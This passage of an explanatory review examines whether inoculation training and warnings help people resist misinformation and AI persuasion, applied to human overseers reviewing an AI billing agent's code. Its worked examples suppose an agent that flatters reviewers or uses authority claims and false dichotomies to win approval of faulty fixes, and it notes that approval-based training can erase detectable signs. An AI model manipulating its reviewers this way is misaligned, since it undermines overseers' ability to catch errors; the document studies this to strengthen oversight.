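The participants had also rated three true tweets, which Basol and colleagues left out of their analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the raw data from this paper and four others. The five papers tested Bad News or Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation.

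Their method uses the whole rating scale. They first counted only ratings of 7 as "true" and calculated the share of true items and the share of fake items that passed. Then they did the same for ratings of 6 or more, 5 or more, and so on. Plotting these pairs of shares produces a curve, and the area under it measures discernment without assuming that impressions follow a bell curve. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect discernment gives 1. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the reviewer would score about 0.86 before training and 0.92 after the training that improved discernment.

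In the data from Basol and colleagues, the area rose from 0.73 before Bad News to 0.75 afterwards, but the change was not significant. Suspicion rose by 0.47 standard deviations, as players marked down true tweets along with fake ones. Even if the small gain in discernment was real, with an equivalent gain the reviewer in the example would catch about 63 wrong outputs instead of 60.

The other papers mostly showed the same pattern. The table gives the average changes from before to after, in standard deviations:

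| | Bad News or Go Viral! | Tetris or no activity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

These figures are good evidence that the games make people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that they do nothing for discernment. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the games could have slightly harmed discernment or moderately improved it. The unqualified claim in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

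A rise in suspicion on this kind of measure can also be harmless. In the worked example, c fell from 0.51 to 0.30 when discernment improved, although the reviewer rejected no more good outputs than before. It fell because c depends on the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when wrong outputs start to look worse. In the first large study of Bad News (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), belief in the fake headlines fell and belief in the true ones hardly changed, but the measure of suspicion still went up. An employer needs to know whether people came to reject more true items.

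*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a later and better test, in which four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria each tried to replicate the 2020 experiment. They had 353 participants in all and used eight true tweets instead of three. All four teams found the drop in belief in fake tweets, which averaged 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true tweets also dropped, by 0.51. Discernment did not improve, and the data favoured no effect on it over some effect by about eight to one.

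### The reply

Supporters of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. If this is right and holds for AI outputs, inoculated overseers would catch more errors without rejecting more good work.

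In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration, and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. They could therefore share a flaw, and adding more experiments with the same flaw would not reveal it. For example, if the group's fake headlines tend to have clear but unrealistic signs of being fake, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging real news. Stafford does not know whether the experiments have such a flaw.

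Another large analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false, but no better at telling false items from true ones. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that participants could have judged better if they had tried harder, which is a simpler explanation for poor judgement than ignorance of manipulation techniques.

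The newest experiment, which concerns the most impressive result for the game Bad News, found neither benefit nor harm. That result came from a 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues of 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities, in which discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations, even by the stricter method. However, all participants rated the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards. If the second set was easier, they would have seemed to improve even if they had learned nothing.

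Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but reversed the order of the two sets for 76 of them. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Overall, suspicion did not change significantly either. It rose slightly only among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order.

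This casts serious doubt on the Indian result but does not quite refute it. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The headlines were also older by then, and the participants came from an online panel instead of universities. Like Iyengar and colleagues, they had no control group, and each test contained only two true headlines, so one misleading headline can change the result.

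### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of games, messages and other formats. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20. But Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the studies shared by Lu's and Modirrousta-Galian's analyses, inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news. Games may therefore make people suspicious in a way that a plain written refutation does not.

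Format cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Simchon and colleagues report better discernment after games too. The choice of test items matters at least as much. One of the true headlines in the 2019 study was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Participants gave the true headlines an average of 6.1 out of 7 before they played, and 15 minutes of Bad News was very unlikely to make them doubt such widely reported news. The fake headlines were obscure inventions, such as a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. With items this mismatched, even training that only made people more suspicious would appear to improve their discernment.

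Results can also depend heavily on the test items, as another experiment from the group behind the game shows. In 2020, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested people on two sets of tweets. After playing Bad News, people became more suspicious of tweets in the set where true and fake were harder to tell apart, by 0.39 standard deviations, but their suspicion of the easier set barely changed. This is a bad sign for AI review, because the outputs that most need a human check are the ones that are hard to judge.

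Using different items in the second test can also make people appear to improve when they haven't. In an experiment on Go Viral!, people who had played Tetris were better at telling true from fake news a week later, apparently because the headlines in the second test were easier. Researchers can avoid this by counterbalancing, or giving half the participants the two sets of items in the opposite order, as Seabrooke and colleagues did. An employer who tests overseers before and after a course should do the same, because an easier second batch of pull requests could make a useless course look effective.

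Finally, participants in some experiments judge how reliable or accurate an item is, while in others they judge how manipulative it is. Someone can correctly judge that a headline is manipulative and still not know whether it is true. For example, the headline *Your children are breathing poison every day* is manipulative, but it might be a fair description of the air in a particular city.

Inoculation produces uneven gains even when participants are asked to judge manipulation itself. *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics* describes a test of three short videos, on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts, with 1,583 people. All three helped people detect the relevant kind of manipulative content, but only the polarisation video made them significantly better at distinguishing manipulative from non-manipulative content.

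Judgements of truth are closer to what overseers do. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* includes an inoculation that focused on accuracy. People who received it were slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. They did no better on false statements supporting action, and their judgements of true statements on either side hardly changed. The gain is mildly encouraging because it came without a general rise in suspicion, but it is small, comes from an exploratory analysis and covers only one of four kinds of statement.

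Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why Bad News in particular might not improve discernment. The game teaches people to spot fake news but teaches them little about recognising true news, which is half the task. The techniques it covers may not be unique to fake news, since reputable newspapers also covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way. And people may judge news mostly by knowledge they cannot put into words. In another experiment by members of the same team, participants did better than chance despite saying they mostly guessed or used intuition. A list of six techniques adds little to such knowledge. Practice with many examples might add more, and one team improved discernment slightly by adding feedback exercises after the game.

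For games, the independent tests by the Victoria students and the Southampton team deserve more weight than the number of experiments with favourable results. Neither test found that games improved discernment, and the students used more true items than most earlier studies. The evidence on videos and written messages is more favourable but still disputed.

The effect of the extra suspicion on overseers is harder to predict. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined data from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants, and found that people already err towards doubting true news. More suspicion would worsen this error. The reviewers in the 2024 experiment on reinforcement learning, however, accepted many wrong answers. Training that only raised suspicion might help people like them for a while, but they would also reject more correct answers, and overseers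 who keep rejecting good work are likely to lose faith in their new caution.

### Spotting manipulation without spotting falsehood

The best test of whether recognising a tactic improves verdicts measures the two separately. Most earlier studies asked people to identify techniques in invented posts that made no claim that could be judged true or false. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) instead used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false. Some headlines were emotionally manipulative and others were not, so participants could not judge truth by tone.

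In five studies with 7,286 people, an inoculation video about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This is the most troubling result so far for proposals to inoculate overseers.

The verdicts did improve when Pennycook and colleagues added an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether things are true. According to a summary by the Harvard School of Public Health, people who received the prompt before watching the video became better at separating true headlines from false ones. The researchers suspect that people often overlook accuracy when they read social media. In the interview *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook says that people deciding whether to share a post think about whether it is important or makes them look good, and truth becomes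 a lower priority.

One problem with giving overseers a video and a reminder is that the combination worked by increasing belief in true headlines. If overseers responded in the same way, the reviewer in the worked example would reject fewer than 190 good outputs but would still approve the 40 bad ones, which the reviewer is there to catch.

The other problem is that overseers already know they are supposed to judge accuracy. Somebody scrolling through a feed may need reminding, but a reviewer's job is to decide whether the billing change works. Reviewers also think about deadlines, the tidiness of the code, and colleagues waiting for the fix, so a reminder such as "Does this calculate refunds correctly?" might help a tired reviewer. But it would help by naming what to check, and the reviewer could follow it without knowing anything about manipulation.

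### When true claims use the same tactics

Readers often judge true claims more harshly when those claims use persuasive tactics. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. The experiment tested how seven common persuasion techniques affected agreement with the statements.

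Overall, the techniques backfired, mainly by lowering agreement with the true claims. Name-calling and thought-terminating clichés (stock phrases that shut down discussion) made people agree less with both true and false claims. Appeals to authority and false dichotomies were more dangerous because they increased agreement with false claims relative to true ones.

These results help show which tactics a training course should cover. People with no special training already dislike insults and slogans, so warning overseers about them would mostly encourage them to mark down true statements for ugly wording. A course on appeals to authority and false dichotomies, both among the billing agent's tactics, would be more useful. However, the results come from arguments about climate change, on which many people have firm views, and these techniques may work differently on someone reading about a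 rounding function.

The experiment concerns how people react to tactics. How much a tactic reveals about an output is a separate question, and depends on how often the tactic appears in wrong outputs and in right ones. Suppose an agent flatters the reviewer in 30% of its wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones, which are invented rates that give flattery some value as a warning sign. Among the 2,000 outputs in the worked example, 30 wrong ones and 380 right ones would contain flattery. An overseer who spotted every instance would learn only that a flattering output has a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for outputs in general. Rejecting all the flattering outputs would make no sense, because 380 of the 410 are right. Flattery as a rejection rule would have a d′ of about 0.32, far below the 1.53 that the reviewer achieved without it.

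A tactic would be a much better sign of a wrong output if it were five times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. Some tactics may be like this. For example, an agent that has failed to find a bug may have more reason to talk about auditors than one that has found it. But an employer would have to keep measuring this for each model, because training on human approval tends to remove the signs that reviewers have learned to catch.

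A better argument for teaching tactics holds even if they are unrelated to whether an output is correct. Persuasive wording would still affect how convincing the output looks, which adds noise to the overseer's judgement. An overseer may accept a faulty fix because its tone is confident, or reject a sound one because its tone is awkward. Learning to disregard tone would leave the overseer with better evidence. Suppose that wording accounts for a fifth of the variation in how convincing outputs look, both among good outputs and among bad ones. Removing that variation would raise the reviewer's d′ from 1.53 to about 1.72. With wrong rejections still at 190, the reviewer would then catch about 67 errors instead of 60.

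This improvement is worthwhile and might also explain why the video and the accuracy prompt together increased belief in true headlines. People may have stopped distrusting true stories because of their emotional language. Pennycook and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their video alone produced no such benefit, so recognising a tactic evidently isn't enough to make people disregard it.

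The wording of a training course could therefore make a large difference. A course that calls flattery a warning sign may lead overseers to reject good work because it is politely described. A better course would teach that flattery is no evidence either way about whether refunds work, and that overseers should run a refund test, which does separate good changes from bad ones. To find out whether this second wording works, a trainer could take correct and faulty changes, write a flattering and a neutral description of each, and give overseers a balanced mix. The trainer would need to count both the good changes overseers reject and the bad ones they approve.

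## Warnings and inoculation tested against AI persuasion

Several experiments have tested warnings or training on people facing persuasion by AI chatbots, which, unlike headlines, can answer objections and try again. Warnings that an AI may be trying to persuade people have worked best, cutting changes of opinion by up to half, while warnings that AI makes mistakes have had weak and mixed effects. But most of these experiments measured only how much people's opinions changed, and in one of them the people who resisted were rejecting true claims.

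### Warnings about persuasion

The largest reduction in persuasion came from a 57-word warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed it to Americans before a conversation with a language model. Participants read that models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue.

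In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly assigned side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Participants rated their views before and after the discussion, mostly on 100-point scales.

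People who had read the warning changed their views 48.1% less than people who had not, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In absolute terms, the reduction was about two points out of 100. (Unwarned people moved by 8.4 points on average, but this varied a lot between topics, and the researchers averaged the percentage reductions for each topic. That is why 48.1% is not simply two points divided by 8.4.)

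Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable additional effect. Attitude change fell by 3.2 points with the general warning alone and by 3.5 points when people also knew the model's side. Both estimates have a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected specifically against persuasion. This is only mildly reassuring for review work, because someone can trust AI in general and still discount everything in the current conversation, including what is true. The experiments could not detect this because the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides and no correct answer.

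DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings against an AI that argued for the expert view. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds in three exchanges and was instructed not to fabricate evidence.

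Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger warning, which reduced it by 28%, added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4% gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. An overseer who reacted the same way would reject a correct fix because of its source.

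People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more with the model, so a warning may counteract the reluctance to argue with machines that Tomaino reported. McGuire also wanted his students to argue back, but here people were defending a mistake.

A fourth group read a more even-handed notice stating that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The model persuaded these people about as much as it persuaded people who had read nothing.

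### Training before the conversation

Training takes longer than a warning and should achieve more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, an online tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, then imitate example answers, then choose between two answers as a reward model would. They also learn how models pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals and personal details. Like players of Bad News, they produce the kind of content they should later resist, in this case persuasive messages about losing weight.

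The 274 participants either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and labelled certain hotels "Featured". The money was not real, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it were.

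Across the three scenarios, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the group that watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent that had no cause. If the average effect held in that scenario, the tutorial would lower that to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

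The tutorial made people less likely to agree to legitimate requests as well as malicious ones, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build a general resistance. They see hints of better judgement in the amounts people offered. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial offered more to the charity than the others ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But only about a dozen people in the video group had agreed to pay that agent, so a few large sums could have produced the difference.

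It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 on a ten-item questionnaire), but this did not explain the effect, because people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI did not explain it either. The tutorial may have worked as a long warning, since it dealt with manipulation by AI and participants met a persuasive AI soon afterwards. Comparing it with a 57-word warning would show whether the 15-minute tutorial adds anything beyond the warning.

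The most direct test of prebunking against a chatbot is in *AI Watchdog*. In it, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation, and the chatbot behaved manipulatively at ten fixed points. For example, it flattered them, claimed to have human memories, or described one hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence.

One group first read a briefing that defined five kinds of manipulation. Another read the briefing and then wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing, but a separate program monitored their conversations, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. The table shows how often each group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, and how many of the manipulative messages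 they flagged as suspicious:

| Group | Followed the recommendation | Flagged the message |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning did significantly better than no help. But each group had just 30 people. Both briefed groups followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than the group with no help, and neither differed significantly from the group with dismissable warnings. These results therefore don't show that prebunking failed, although writing an example seems to have added nothing to the briefing.

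The flagging results fit less well with inoculation theory. 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, and the dismissable warnings changed what people did without significantly increasing flagging. People who scored well on a separate test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed the chatbot's recommendations just as often. Recognising manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate skills.

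Following the chatbot was also not always a mistake. At eight of the ten points, people accepted or declined a suggestion, and a chatbot that flatters people can still make good suggestions. The choice of hotel is more informative because the hotel the chatbot favoured cost more and had lower ratings, which people could check online. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings.

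The program that triggered the warnings also raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of its alerts came at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. The main measure covered only the planned manipulation, so it could not show whether false alarms also led people to reject good suggestions.

In another experiment, an AI provided the inoculation. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built MindFort, a website on which a GPT-4o chatbot challenges a true belief and helps the user refute common misconceptions about it. Each of the 61 participants covered four topics, such as dental hygiene and binge drinking. They prepared for one by talking to the chatbot, for another by reading an essay that supported the true belief, and for a third by writing their own refutations.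 They did not prepare for the fourth. They then read a persuasive essay against each belief and rated their certainty on the 15-point scale McGuire had used.

After the hostile essay, certainty fell by 0.5 points among people who had talked to the chatbot, compared with 1.6 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.2 with no preparation. These figures exclude extreme scores. The difference between the chatbot and no preparation was significant, but in a further analysis that accounted for differences between people and between topics, it shrank to 0.32 points and was no longer significant.

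Measured from the start of each lesson, certainty fell least with the supportive essay, by 0.54 points compared with 1.35 with the chatbot, though this difference was not significant either. The experiment gives little reason to prefer a chatbot to a page of text. It also cannot show whether inoculation works against an AI that argues back, because the attack was a fixed essay.

### Warnings about mistakes

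Many people who use AI at work already see a small notice that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had rejected. Some also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

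Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. They ignored most of the advice even without the notice, so it had little to prevent. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect, as the interval ranged from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them.

More importantly, Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who changed their mind was not making an error. The notice did not make students noticeably more resistant to ChatGPT's advice, but the trial cannot show whether such a notice helps people catch bad advice.

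A fuller explanation of AI's weaknesses does at least change what people think of AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers chose this topic because people tend to know of it without having a firm view on it.

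Some participants first read a source-focused inoculation, a passage on how AI can repeat human biases and invent information. All participants then rated their trust in AI and their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics. In both experiments, the inoculation lowered trust in AI but did not significantly lower agreement with the article's position.

In the first experiment, with 603 people, the data favoured no effect on agreement over some effect by nearly six to one. ChatGPT's standard notice, shown to some people after the article, did no better. In the second experiment, with 620 people, inoculation lowered agreement by 0.25 standard deviations. The reduction was not statistically significant, but with only about 100 people per group, the experiment would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time.

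The second inoculation closely matched the article. Participants read that AI can invent statistics and attribute them to real or made-up experts. They then read about research by a Professor Michael Roberts, who does not exist, showing a 30% increase in innovation and patent filings. Participants could know about this tactic without realizing that Roberts was an example of it.

Other participants read the article and then a 77-word debunking, which contained a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and some criticisms of the theory. The debunking significantly lowered agreement, by 0.36 standard deviations. However, its effect did not differ significantly from the inoculation's, so the experiment does not establish that debunking works better. Agreement among people who received both was statistically indistinguishable from agreement among people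 who had never read the misleading arguments.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that inoculated people distrusted the source but did not know enough economics to find fault with the article. They also suggest that people may have ignored the warning because they were already confident they could spot misinformation. If a lack of knowledge was the problem, a debunking would help by supplying the missing facts. But overseers can't expect anyone to debunk an AI's output for them, because finding its flaws is their job.

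Two other experiments found that even a general notice can help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 answers written by GPT-3.5. Six were correct, six contained minor fabrications and six major ones. Some participants saw the same tag on every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

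The tag lowered people's ratings of fabricated answers without significantly affecting their ratings of correct ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. The effect was small, though, and some of the fabrications were obvious, such as a major one that described something white as "a brilliant shade of neon green".

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. People first answered on their own. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and they could change their answers. In one group, the advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

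On the logic questions, this reminder led people to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad. On the counting task, they relied less on the advice overall but were no better at choosing when to follow it. Highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest did not significantly improve these choices on either task, and neither did withholding the model's final answer so that people had to work it out from its reasoning.

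Even on the logic questions, the reminder did not significantly raise the number of correct final answers. Across all groups, people answered 36% correctly on their own and 46% after the model's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model.

### How closely these tasks resemble review

An overseer judges outputs that are right or wrong, sees sound and faulty ones mixed together, and can usually do some checking. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these features:

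| Experiment | What people judged | Was there a right answer? | Were good and bad outputs mixed? | Resemblance to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Their own political views | No | No | Slight |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Their own economic beliefs | Yes, by the economists' consensus | No, the AI argued for the consensus | Slight |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether to pay, or which hotel to book | Not a clear one | No, each person met one agent | Slight |
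| *AI Watchdog* | Whether to follow suggestions | For the hotel | Yes, but the main measure covered only the manipulative ones | Moderate |
| Szabó and colleagues | Their certainty about a true claim | Yes | No, every essay was misleading | Slight |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Which of two diagnoses to choose | No | No | Moderate |
| Spearing and colleagues | Statements about economic policy | Not a clear one | No, the article was misleading | Slight |
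| Nahar and colleagues | The accuracy of AI answers | Yes | Yes | Fairly close |
| Bo and colleagues | Logic questions and counts of beans or sweets | Yes for logic, and degrees of error for counts | Yes | Fairly close |

The medical trial gets a higher rating than its lack of right answers might suggest because the students had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice on a professional question. People in the two closest experiments could check less than most overseers can. Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people could not simply look up, whereas someone reviewing the billing change can run it.

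The two closest experiments tested short notices, without weakened examples or refutation. None of the nine experiments inoculated people and then measured how well they distinguished correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, so the case for inoculating overseers still rests on less direct evidence, such as the disputed research on headlines.

### Why some warnings worked better than others

These results do not clearly show that warnings protect opinions but not factual judgements. A short warning did halve the change in political attitudes, while a misleading article influenced people's reasoning even after a detailed inoculation. But Spearing and colleagues measured agreement with statements about economic policy, which is close to measuring opinion, and the medical students had no opportunity to make a factual error. The experiment that tested false facts most directly, by Nahar and colleagues,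 found that a notice helped.

Whether people had an opinion to defend may matter. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants did, and they could respond to the warning just by keeping their opinion, which takes no special knowledge. Most readers of the article on trickle-down economics had no firm view. This difference fits McGuire's theory and is probably part of the explanation.

But having an opinion is not enough to make a warning work. All of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had an opinion, and the even-handed notice did not make them more resistant. The medical students had just committed to a diagnosis, and they stuck to it equally often with and without a notice.

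An employer could ask overseers to work out their own fix for the rounding error before they open the agent's, so that they have a position of their own to defend. This would make them think about the problem, but an overseer whose first idea was wrong would then have a reason to reject a correct fix.

The type of content could matter too. People can discount a one-sided argument without finding anything wrong with it, by assuming that the other side also has good points and changing their minds a little less. This does not work for a false factual claim in an AI's output. An overseer who becomes slightly less sure that a program calculates refunds correctly still has to approve or reject the change.

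This is a good reason to expect less from warnings in review work, but it does not explain the experimental results very well. The article in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment was a one-sided argument, and inoculation still had no detectable effect on agreement with it.

The kind of doubt a warning raises fits the results better. A more specific warning does not always help, since knowing which side the model would take had no detectable added effect. A suspected motive may matter more. Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone had told the model to manipulate people, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's successful warnings suggested that the model favoured the opposing party.

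The notices that failed to increase resistance mostly described bias and mistakes as unintended faults, which may explain why they failed. Spearing and colleagues' second inoculation did mention people who use AI to mislead others for their own gain, and it may have had a small effect. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared a warning about deliberate persuasion with one about unintended mistakes on the same task.

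If this is right, a warning about mistakes may create doubt, but it probably works only if people can also verify the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Someone who doubts the advice on a logic question can reread the question and recheck the argument, but someone who doubts an estimate of the beans in a jar can do little except guess again. The warning did not improve people's choices on the bean task.

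*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. Both give a reader something to check. Explanations in general increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

A warning about motives is therefore a poor model for training overseers, even though it produced the largest effect. It makes people resist an AI whether it is right or wrong. It could also mislead them about the billing agent, which has no intention to deceive.

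Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a particular AI tends to fail. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains. For the billing agent, the description might be "This agent's changes often break refunds." A reviewer could then run a refund test and still approve the change if it passed. But someone would first have to keep a record of the agent's mistakes.

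## Whether protection carries over to new tactics and new tasks

An overseer takes a course and then reviews outputs that the trainer has never seen. Suppose the course used news posts to teach people about emotional language and false dichotomies. The overseer of the billing fix may have to apply it in four new circumstances:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | The course showed a false dichotomy about schools and crime. The agent writes, "We either merge this now or keep overcharging people." |
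| The tactic | The agent claims that bank auditors use its method, and the course did not cover claimed authority. |
| The lack of a prompt | Nobody asks the overseer whether the description is manipulative. |
| The material | The overseer practised on headlines and now has to judge code. |

There is good evidence that training carries over to new wording. The evidence on whether it carries over to new tactics, or helps people notice tactics without being prompted, is weak and mixed. None of the experiments described here tested whether training on news posts helps people review AI work.

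### New examples of a taught tactic

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique. Participants watched one of these or an unrelated video, then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, they saw at random either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length.

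The videos took their examples from fiction and comedy, including the cartoon *Family Guy*, so people had to recognise the technique in new material. The table shows how much better they became at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations:

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
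| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gains in recognition are substantial for 90 seconds of training, but the gains in trust and sharing are less than half as large for nearly every video. An overseer's verdict is more like deciding what to trust or share than like naming a technique. The manipulative posts were not necessarily false, so even the middle column does not measure whether people could tell true from false.

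The effect was much smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, they showed some viewers a headline, such as one that presented better schools and less street crime as the only two options, and asked which technique it used. They collected 22,632 answers from viewers and from similar people who had not seen the advertisements. Viewers did better by 0.09 on a standard scale for comparing proportions, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. Members of the team later reported the gain as about 5% to 10%. This is probably a relative increase, because an effect of 0.09 is at most 4.5 percentage points.

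In that later paper, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues found a far larger effect on Instagram. They showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. One to ten days later, 59.6% of those who had watched at least half of it identified the manipulation in a headline, versus 38.2% of a comparison group.

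This 21-point gain is much less convincing than it looks. The poll had one headline and two possible answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. The video had used an example of fearmongering, so anyone who remembered it could have picked the right answer without examining the headline. With no neutral headline, the poll could not show whether viewers had started seeing fearmongering where there was none. Only about 12% of the people the advertisement reached watched enough of it to qualify, and fewer than 1% of those who saw the poll answered it. The researchers could not fully randomise the groups, so they used birth months as an approximation.

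PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026) has the most encouraging results. PERIL, an American research group that studies extremism, ran two randomised studies with more than 6,000 adults. Its videos explained techniques used in antisemitic claims, such as raising misleading questions to cast doubt on settled facts. In the first study, 72% of viewers recognised the technique in a post that had nothing to do with antisemitism, compared with 43% of people who had watched no video. The second study covered three more techniques and found gains of 21 to 35 points.

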